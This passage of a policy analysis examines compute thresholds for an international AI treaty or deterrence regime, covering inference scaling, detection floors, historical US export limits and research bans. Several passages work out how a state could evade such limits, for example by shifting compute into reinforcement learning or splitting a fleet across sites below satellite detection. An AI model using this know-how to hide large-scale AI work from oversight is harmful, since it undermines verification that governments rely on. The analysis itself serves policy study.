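Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. At the cited rates, four tenfold increases in inference are worth between 81 and 10,000 times as much pretraining, so this thousandfold gain is possible if performance doesn't level off first. In that case, a model at MIRI's limit could match one at the highest limit in any of the published proposals. Scher and colleagues could not count the extra inference as a training run, because it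 changes no parameters.

A state could use the extra performance only selectively, because with 100 times as much inference per task, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks. Anyone who steals the weights also needs all that computing, so Ord expects theft and open publication to matter somewhat less. But a state may need only a few answers, such as a better training algorithm or a way into a rival's networks, and it could use far more inference for those.

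In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI argued that the cost may not be a lasting obstacle because the price of a given capability falls quickly. It agreed that, for problems a model can already solve with enough effort, more inference is often cheaper than more reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning can also enable a model to do tasks that it could not do before with any amount of inference. A state that wanted the strongest possible AI would have good reason to invest in both.

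### Turning inference into training

Developers can also use inference scaling to produce training data. Ord describes a cycle in which a model works on problems with much extra compute, a new version learns to give the same answers quickly, and the process repeats with that version.

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. At each move, the program searched through thousands of possible continuations, and its developers trained it to predict the results of the search. Within 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days its rating was 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. The final model still reached 3,055 without any search, so its weights now held much of the skill that had once required heavy computing.

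Go is unusually easy to score because it has a clear winner. In October 2025 Ord had seen no sign that a laboratory had made the full cycle work for language models, and thought it might stall early. If it did work, a company could substantially improve its best model without outsiders knowing. Scher and colleagues' definition of a training run includes repeated self-play, so it would cover this training, but a rival without inspectors would see only a data centre that seemed to be answering questions.

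Ord suggests that regulators set a second, lower threshold for models post-trained to use heavy inference. For example, a rule might cover these models from 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining and every other model above 10²⁶. Another option is to test what a model can do with a large inference budget. Both could work for a regulator with access to the company, but a foreign government can't tell what post-training a secret model has had and can't test it. Ord doesn't recommend abandoning compute thresholds, because models with more training also gain from inference and are still likely to be the strongest.

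### A fleet on the training cluster

A cluster that has just trained a model can immediately run a great many copies of it. If the model has N parameters and its developer trained it on D tokens, the training took about 6ND operations. Generating a token takes about 2N, so in the same time and at the same utilisation the cluster can generate:

tokens = 6ND ÷ 2N = 3D

For example, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation take 29 days to train a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. By the formula, the same chips could generate 100 trillion tokens over the next 29 days, or about 40 million a second. At 10% utilisation, they could generate about 10 million a second.

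Hendrycks and colleagues imagined 10,000 AI researchers working at 100 times human pace. People speak at roughly three tokens a second. If they also think at that rate, the AI researchers would together generate 3 million tokens a second and need about 30,000 H100s, less than a third of the cluster.

This is a rough minimum. Each copy would have to write 300 tokens a second, and having each chip work on fewer answers at once to reach that speed lowers its utilisation. If the model needed ten times as much reasoning for each step, the fleet would need 300,000 chips. The AI researchers would also run experiments, which use most of the research compute at the companies Denain and Wu studied.

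On the other hand, the copies hardly need to communicate, so they don't have to be in one place. Thirty thousand H100s draw about 30 MW, which a satellite could probably detect at a single site. Four sites with 7,500 each would each be below the 10 MW detection floor.

### What each trigger would catch

Under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP on pretraining, a state could stop at 9 × 10²⁵ and then use 100,000 H100s for six months of reinforcement learning. Even at 10% utilisation, that would add 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP without breaking the limit. Under a limit on all training, the state would exceed 10²⁶ after about 12 days of reinforcement learning, but a rival would need a source inside the project to know. Neither limit would apply to running many copies of a finished model as AI researchers without updating its weights.

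A limit on cluster size depends less on what the chips are doing. If the limit were 50,000 H100-equivalents, the site in this example would exceed it before training began, and the rival could have noticed the site during construction. The 30,000-chip fleet would fall under the limit. A lower limit would cover the fleet if it were at one site, but it would also cover many more companies that were only serving customers. It would miss a fleet spread over several sites unless the two governments counted those sites as one cluster.

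Spreading out its chips does not help a state evade a limit on its national stock, but the limit would have to be extremely low to rule out such a fleet. Thirty thousand H100-equivalents are less than 2% of China's estimated stock at the end of 2025 and 0.2% of America's. A higher limit could still restrict the number and size of the fleets, though a rival would not know whether the state was running any. Epoch AI thinks the leading laboratories' share of AI computing could become much larger within a few years. A country's total stock would then better indicate how much computing its leading developers had.

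## Whether thresholds must keep falling

Developers get more capability each year from the same number of operations, so a government that set a compute limit today would have to keep revising it. Whether to lower or raise the limit depends on its purpose.

### Limits for danger and limits for the frontier

If a government wants a limit to mark a fixed level of danger, it must lower that limit each year by a factor of g, the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency.

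A government may instead want the limit to cover only the few largest projects. That limit has to rise, because the largest projects keep growing. Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months, or fourfold a year. If both limits start at 10²⁶ FLOP and g is 3, then after three years the danger limit should be 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the frontier limit 6.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 1,700 times as high.

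European law mixes the two purposes. The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is supposed to mark a fixed level of capability, but the advice to raise it to 10²⁶ makes sense mainly if the aim is to cover only the most advanced models or if the original number was too cautious.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from November 2025, draws a different distinction, between people who want to prevent superintelligence and people who might want to stop AI from advancing beyond today's best models at all, such as those worried about jobs. MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence, but it recommends staying below today's models as a precaution. Both aims cap AI at a fixed level of capability, so both require the compute limit to keep falling.

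Deterrence needs a threshold based on danger because it aims to stop a particular kind of AI. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want ordinary AI services to continue undisturbed, and the sites that run those services keep getting bigger. A single threshold can serve both aims only while dangerous AI needs much more compute than commercial projects use.

### How the United States raised its computer limits

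Washington has long experience of moving a limit on computing power, nearly all of it upwards. In the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to sell fast computers to countries such as China, India and Russia. The government measured speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven revisions between 1993 and January 2002, which together raised the limit nearly a thousandfold. (GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, audits the government for Congress.)

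| Date | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| Just before August 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The figures for 1996 come from GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), those for 2000 from the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers*, and the one for 2001 from the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001*. In six years, the limit rose 27-fold for civilian buyers and 95-fold for military buyers. Around the start of April 2000, a Chinese military laboratory needed a licence for a machine that it could buy without one less than a year later.

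As GAO described it in 1998, the Commerce Department reasoned that export controls work only on computers more powerful than those buyers can get elsewhere. If a Japanese company will sell China the same computer, an American licence requirement loses the sale without keeping the computer from China. This is a sound argument for a limit that follows the market, but a machine that could run a weapons simulation in 1996 could still run it in 2002, however widely it was sold.

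From 1998, Congress required the president to report on the military uses of computers between the old limit and the new one, and on how those uses would affect national security. GAO found the reports inadequate every time it checked. The justification for the last increase in the table included a prediction that ten companies would be selling servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors by early 2002. In May, GAO found that only Unisys was making one. Commerce had not studied foreign availability. Officials said this was because industry had made its case informally, which included the argument that foreign competitors would otherwise capture the Chinese market.

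Evasion also pushed the limit up. By 1999, people had linked ordinary, uncontrolled computers into clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit Washington set the following year. The State Department later argued that clustering had made fast computers impossible to control effectively, but a Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster could not match a single powerful machine.

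Other countries moved more slowly. The United States raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS without the agreement of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinated such controls, and State Department officials feared that this would make later agreements harder. The group kept its limit at 28,000 MTOPS until December 2002, when it adopted the higher figure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) put that change into American rules a year later. By 2006 the United States had replaced MTOPS, which experts had been calling outdated since at least 2000. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the latest justification was also incomplete.

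The United States raised its limit when the limit became expensive for industry and easy to evade. A limit tied to a fixed danger would have to fall under those same conditions, despite opposition from the companies that make and use the chips.

### Years until the limit reaches the detection floor

A falling limit eventually reaches a size that a rival cannot find. Let L be today's limit on cluster size and F the detection floor, both in H100-equivalents. After t years the limit is L ÷ gᵗ, and it meets the floor when L ÷ gᵗ = F. Taking logarithms gives:

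t = ln(L ÷ F) ÷ ln(g)

If the limit is 100,000 H100-equivalents and the floor is 10,000, roughly the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably find, then L ÷ F is 10. With g at 3, the limit reaches the floor in 2.30 ÷ 1.10, or 2.1 years. The table shows how long the limit takes to fall from 100,000 to three lower sizes. The last is the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty allows outside monitored facilities.

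| Yearly gain in efficiency | To 10,000 | To 1,000 | To 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | 5.1 years | 10.2 years | 19.4 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8.0 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 3.8 years |

Starting with a limit ten times higher adds 2.1 years at threefold annual progress and one year at tenfold. Enabling satellites to find sites a tenth as large adds the same amount of time, but neither measure changes the eventual result. At threefold progress, the limit would fall from 16 H100s to a single one in another two and a half years. Scher and colleagues warn that widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers, and say that doing so would be morally undesirable in any case.

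Koopmanschap and Barten call the point at which a policy stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They argue that as the limit falls, the search for hidden sites would fail first, because the number of places to check grows quickly. They cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, which is enough power for about 100 H100-equivalents, compared with at most about 1,300 worldwide above 10 MW. Tracking new chips from the factory and watching the chips in declared sites also become more expensive, but remain possible because inspectors follow each chip individually. This is encouraging for a treaty, but two states without one have no inspectors and depend most on the search for hidden sites, which Koopmanschap and Barten expect to fail first.

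The safety margin in MIRI's proposed limit could disappear before a treaty takes effect. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP partly to leave a buffer against better algorithms, and MIRI expected a treaty to take one to two years to come into force. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then produce a model that would have taken 3 to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the limit was set. That range includes DeepSeek-R1, one of the models the limit was meant to stay below. If they improved tenfold a year, the range would be 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. MIRI acknowledges that setting any such limit is a bet that nobody can train superintelligence within it.

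Some readers thought MIRI's limits were too high, and others thought they were too low. One thought superintelligence might take only 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in about 28 hours. Since no government could enforce a limit that low, this reader wanted a plan that didn't depend on enforcing it. MIRI had given little weight to how easily anyone could monitor its limits, although it noted that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one of 10²⁴ FLOP on 1,000 chips.

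Another reader found the limit of 16 H100s too strict and suggested 64, which would be safe only if algorithms nearly stopped improving. The largest training runs used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 50% utilisation, 64 H100s would need some 500 years to match one of these runs, or 50 years if algorithms became ten times as efficient. If efficiency triples each year, algorithms will improve that much in about two years. After five years, they would be 243 times as efficient, and the 64 chips could match the run in two years.

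### What better hardware adds

Faster chips don't change how many operations a dangerous model needs, so they give no reason to lower a limit in FLOP. They do raise the detection floor, because a 10 MW site holds more computing each year. If performance per watt improves by a factor of h a year, the formula becomes:

t = ln(L ÷ F) ÷ (ln(g) + ln(h))

If h is 1.34, the historical rate for AI supercomputers, and g is 3, the limit falls from 100,000 to the rising floor in about 1.7 years instead of 2.1. If g is 10, it takes under 11 months. A limit in megawatts loosens as chips improve, so it would need to fall fourfold a year to hold the danger constant when g is 3 and h is 1.34.

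Koopmanschap and Barten add that training methods that need little communication could make even consumer hardware useful. Scher and colleagues would ban research into such methods, along with the design of more efficient AI chips.

### Three ways to lower a limit

A *declining schedule* is a plan or rule that lowers a compute threshold over time. The simplest is a fixed yearly cut, say to a third of the previous year's figure. Both governments could agree on it once, and companies would know years ahead what they could build. But nobody knows g, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year, with much precision. If g were 10, the limit would be 37 times too high after three years. If it were 1.57, the limit would be seven times too low by then and would forbid a lot of harmless work. A discovery that suddenly cut the compute needed tenfold would also leave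 the schedule about two years behind.

Periodic review lets experts correct such mistakes, but the limit effectively loosens between reviews. The longer the interval, the larger the safety margin has to be at the start:

| Time between cuts | Loosening if g is 3 | Loosening if g is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 6 months | 1.7-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 1 year | 3-fold | 10-fold |
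| 3 years | 27-fold | 1,000-fold |

Official delays add to these intervals. Part of the American increase of August 2000 took effect only the following February, because Congress required a waiting period. That delay was harmless because the limit was rising, but a six-month wait before a cut would give a developer time to finish the run that the cut was supposed to prevent. Even without delays, yearly cuts would lead developers to rush to train before each one, because a run just before the cut could produce the most capable model of the year, and the developer would keep that model afterwards.

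The third design ties cuts to measured efficiency. Each year, experts would find the smallest amount of compute that reached a fixed set of test scores and lower the limit in proportion. Under a similar provision in Scher and colleagues' draft, a technical body could test models trained within the limits to learn what each amount of compute now achieves, then revise the limits. The body would also watch for better ways of using old models, since a new prompting method could make a finished model more dangerous without further training.

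Without a treaty, two rivals could measure efficiency only from published models and what they knew of their own. Each would have a reason to hide its best methods, because a laboratory that reported a tenfold saving would cut its own country's limit tenfold. The measured rate of improvement would therefore probably be too low. A fixed yearly cut has an advantage for deterrence because a rival can read the schedule in advance and check that nobody has changed it to suit the moment. The schedule would still need some way to respond to surprises.

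### Thirty days, then two vetoes

Under MIRI's draft treaty, a director-general appointed jointly by the United States and China could immediately change the training limits, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of forbidden research if waiting posed a security risk. The change would last thirty days, after which it would need the approval of an executive council. At first the council would consist only of the United States and China, and either could veto the change. The council would also hold a review conference every three years, though Scher and colleagues say that AI may require shorter intervals.

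Ordinary progress hardly matters over thirty days. The rule is for discoveries like the tenfold savings that Amodei says companies very occasionally make, because waiting for diplomats after such a discovery could be dangerous.

Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. The same requirement also makes the limits harder to tighten. If the two governments disagree, the old limit returns, and a fixed limit permits more capable AI every year. A state that expected to gain from looser limits could therefore block any cut by withholding its consent. The negotiators could reverse this by writing the yearly cuts into the treaty and requiring consensus to stop them.

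### Lowering a limit that carries a threat

Lowering a deterrence trigger is riskier than making the routine rule changes that companies adapt to, because a lawful site can become a target without anyone there doing anything new. If the limit is 100,000 H100-equivalents and falls threefold a year, a site half that size crosses it in less than eight months. A campus that takes 16 months to build, as Abilene's first building did, would open at more than four times the limit even if its planned size exactly met the limit when construction began. If the limit fell tenfold a year, the campus would open at more than 20 times the limit.

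Governments could exempt existing sites, but those include the most powerful ones, and better algorithms make the same chips more dangerous. They could instead require owners to split a site into smaller, unconnected clusters, which would preserve much of its value for serving customers. But a foreign rival would then need to know how the operator had connected the chips, which satellites cannot show.

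Cluster owners would lose money whether the threshold fell by agreement or under threat. At MIRI's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the chips alone for a cluster of 100,000 cost roughly $3.1 billion. If the threshold fell threefold a year, only a third of those chips could still work together after the first year. MIRI's draft would limit the loss by letting owners keep their chips in monitored facilities and continue running existing models. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes, if it paid compensation. A state that relied on threats would be unlikely to compensate its rival's companies, so those companies would have a strong reason to press their government to defy the new limit.

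The rival might also suspect that a lower threshold is a pretext. Suppose Washington had told Beijing that it would act against any Chinese cluster above 200,000 H100-equivalents, then lowered the threshold to 100,000 shortly before Huawei's campus at Horinger was due to reach 141,000. Washington might have learned of a real advance in algorithms, or it might just want to hold Huawei back. The best evidence to justify the cut could be an American company's secret training method, which Washington would not want to show to China.

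Scher and colleagues anticipate this problem. Their draft would let a state use force only to prevent superintelligence, never as a pretext for taking territory, changing a government, seizing resources or pursuing wider military aims. The state would have to say publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. The other parties would agree not to treat a measured attack as a provocation, and the executive council would review the attack afterwards.

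These rules would make an abuse easier to recognise, but the council needs consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. A clause signed years earlier also seems very unlikely to make either country accept an attack on its own data centres calmly. Without a treaty there would be no review. Announcing the size and date of each cut long in advance would at least show that a state had not chosen the cut with a particular building in mind.

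### Slowing the fall by restricting research

Governments could try to slow the algorithmic progress that forces the limits down. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls limits on large training runs "a solid start" on their own, but the draft treaty also restricts research. Scher and colleagues give three reasons for this: steady progress means inspectors need to monitor smaller clusters, sudden advances can shrink those clusters further with little warning, and a completely different approach to AI might need far less computing than today's methods.

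The draft would restrict methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, would stay legal. Above 10²² FLOP, developers could use only techniques from an approved list, so an unfamiliar method in a monitored run would be evidence of forbidden research. Runs below that level would need no approval. A secret team would have to make training a hundred times as efficient before an unmonitored run could match one at the 10²⁴ limit. That would take about four years if efficiency tripled each year, the usual rate, or two years if it rose tenfold each year.

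Restrictions on research could keep thresholds higher for years even if they only partly succeeded. If they cut g from 3 to 1.3, a limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents would take almost nine years to fall to 10,000, and 33 years to fall to 16. The figure of 1.3 is only an illustration, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave the effect of research bans to future work. Limits on training might slow progress by themselves, if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the benefits of some improvements appear only in large runs.

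Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Their draft would forbid governments to fund, teach or publish prohibited work, or to let anyone else do so. They cite as a precedent the American rule, dating from 1946, that information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. Courts have not settled whether that rule violates the constitutional protection of speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. It would also be hard to separate prohibited research from permitted research, since a method that trains a medical model more cheaply may well do the same for a general one.

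Enforcement would depend on knowing what researchers are doing. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, and think that a few hundred people are critical to frontier work. Inspectors could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. But tens of millions of people may know the basics of AI, and Scher and colleagues concede that a small group with common hardware could escape notice. Critics worry that a government could abuse the power to track researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that a race would create a greater danger of tyranny by leaving superintelligence under the control of perhaps ten people or fewer. That is an adequate reply to people who expect superintelligence soon, but it gives others little reason to accept the surveillance.

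AI systems that do research make enforcement even harder. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models didn't obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much by themselves, but warned that monitoring would become harder as models improved. Developers have since released much stronger models. In the July 2026 version of their proposal, Scher and colleagues still described it as technically sufficient if implemented today, but cautioned that new capabilities or methods could weaken it.

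Restricting research is a way to make a treaty's limits last, but research would be a very poor trigger for deterrence. A rival cannot observe an idea, and a state that threatened to attack over one would have trouble proving that anyone had thought of it.

### Better defences and other evidence

The capability needed to do serious harm can also change. A model that can break into power stations is less of a threat once engineers have secured them, and a state whose submarines are harder to find has less to fear from an AI that searches for submarines. If better defences raise the capability needed, the limit can fall more slowly. In the formula, if defences doubled the compute needed for a dangerous model every year, the limit would fall 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold. It would then take 5.7 years to go from 100,000 H100-equivalents to 10,000.

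Scher and colleagues expect some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, to favour attackers over defenders, and they note that hackers could use AI before defenders have secured critical systems. Superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody had prepared for. Defences are therefore a good reason to raise a limit set because of a specific threat, such as hacking, but a weak reason to raise one set for fear of losing control of superintelligence.

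Governments could also stop lowering the compute limit at the detection floor and use other evidence below it. Ansari argues that compute rules will eventually need support from tests of what models can do, and cites a warning that lowering thresholds enough to catch small dangerous models would disrupt many harmless academic and business uses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, treats training compute as a stand-in until better measures mature. Its *Issue Brief* suggests using compute as one of several triggers for testing a model directly. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), experts generally agreed that different kinds of threshold should serve different purposes but disagreed about the role of training compute.

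Capability tests suit a regulator who can demand access to a model. MIRI objects that they come after training, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous system. A rival state cannot test a secret model, so it would have to rely on informants, intercepted messages, the movements of leading researchers or a refusal to allow inspections. Such evidence can reveal a small project that satellites would miss, but its quality depends on luck and access, and neither government could express it as a numerical threshold in a threat.
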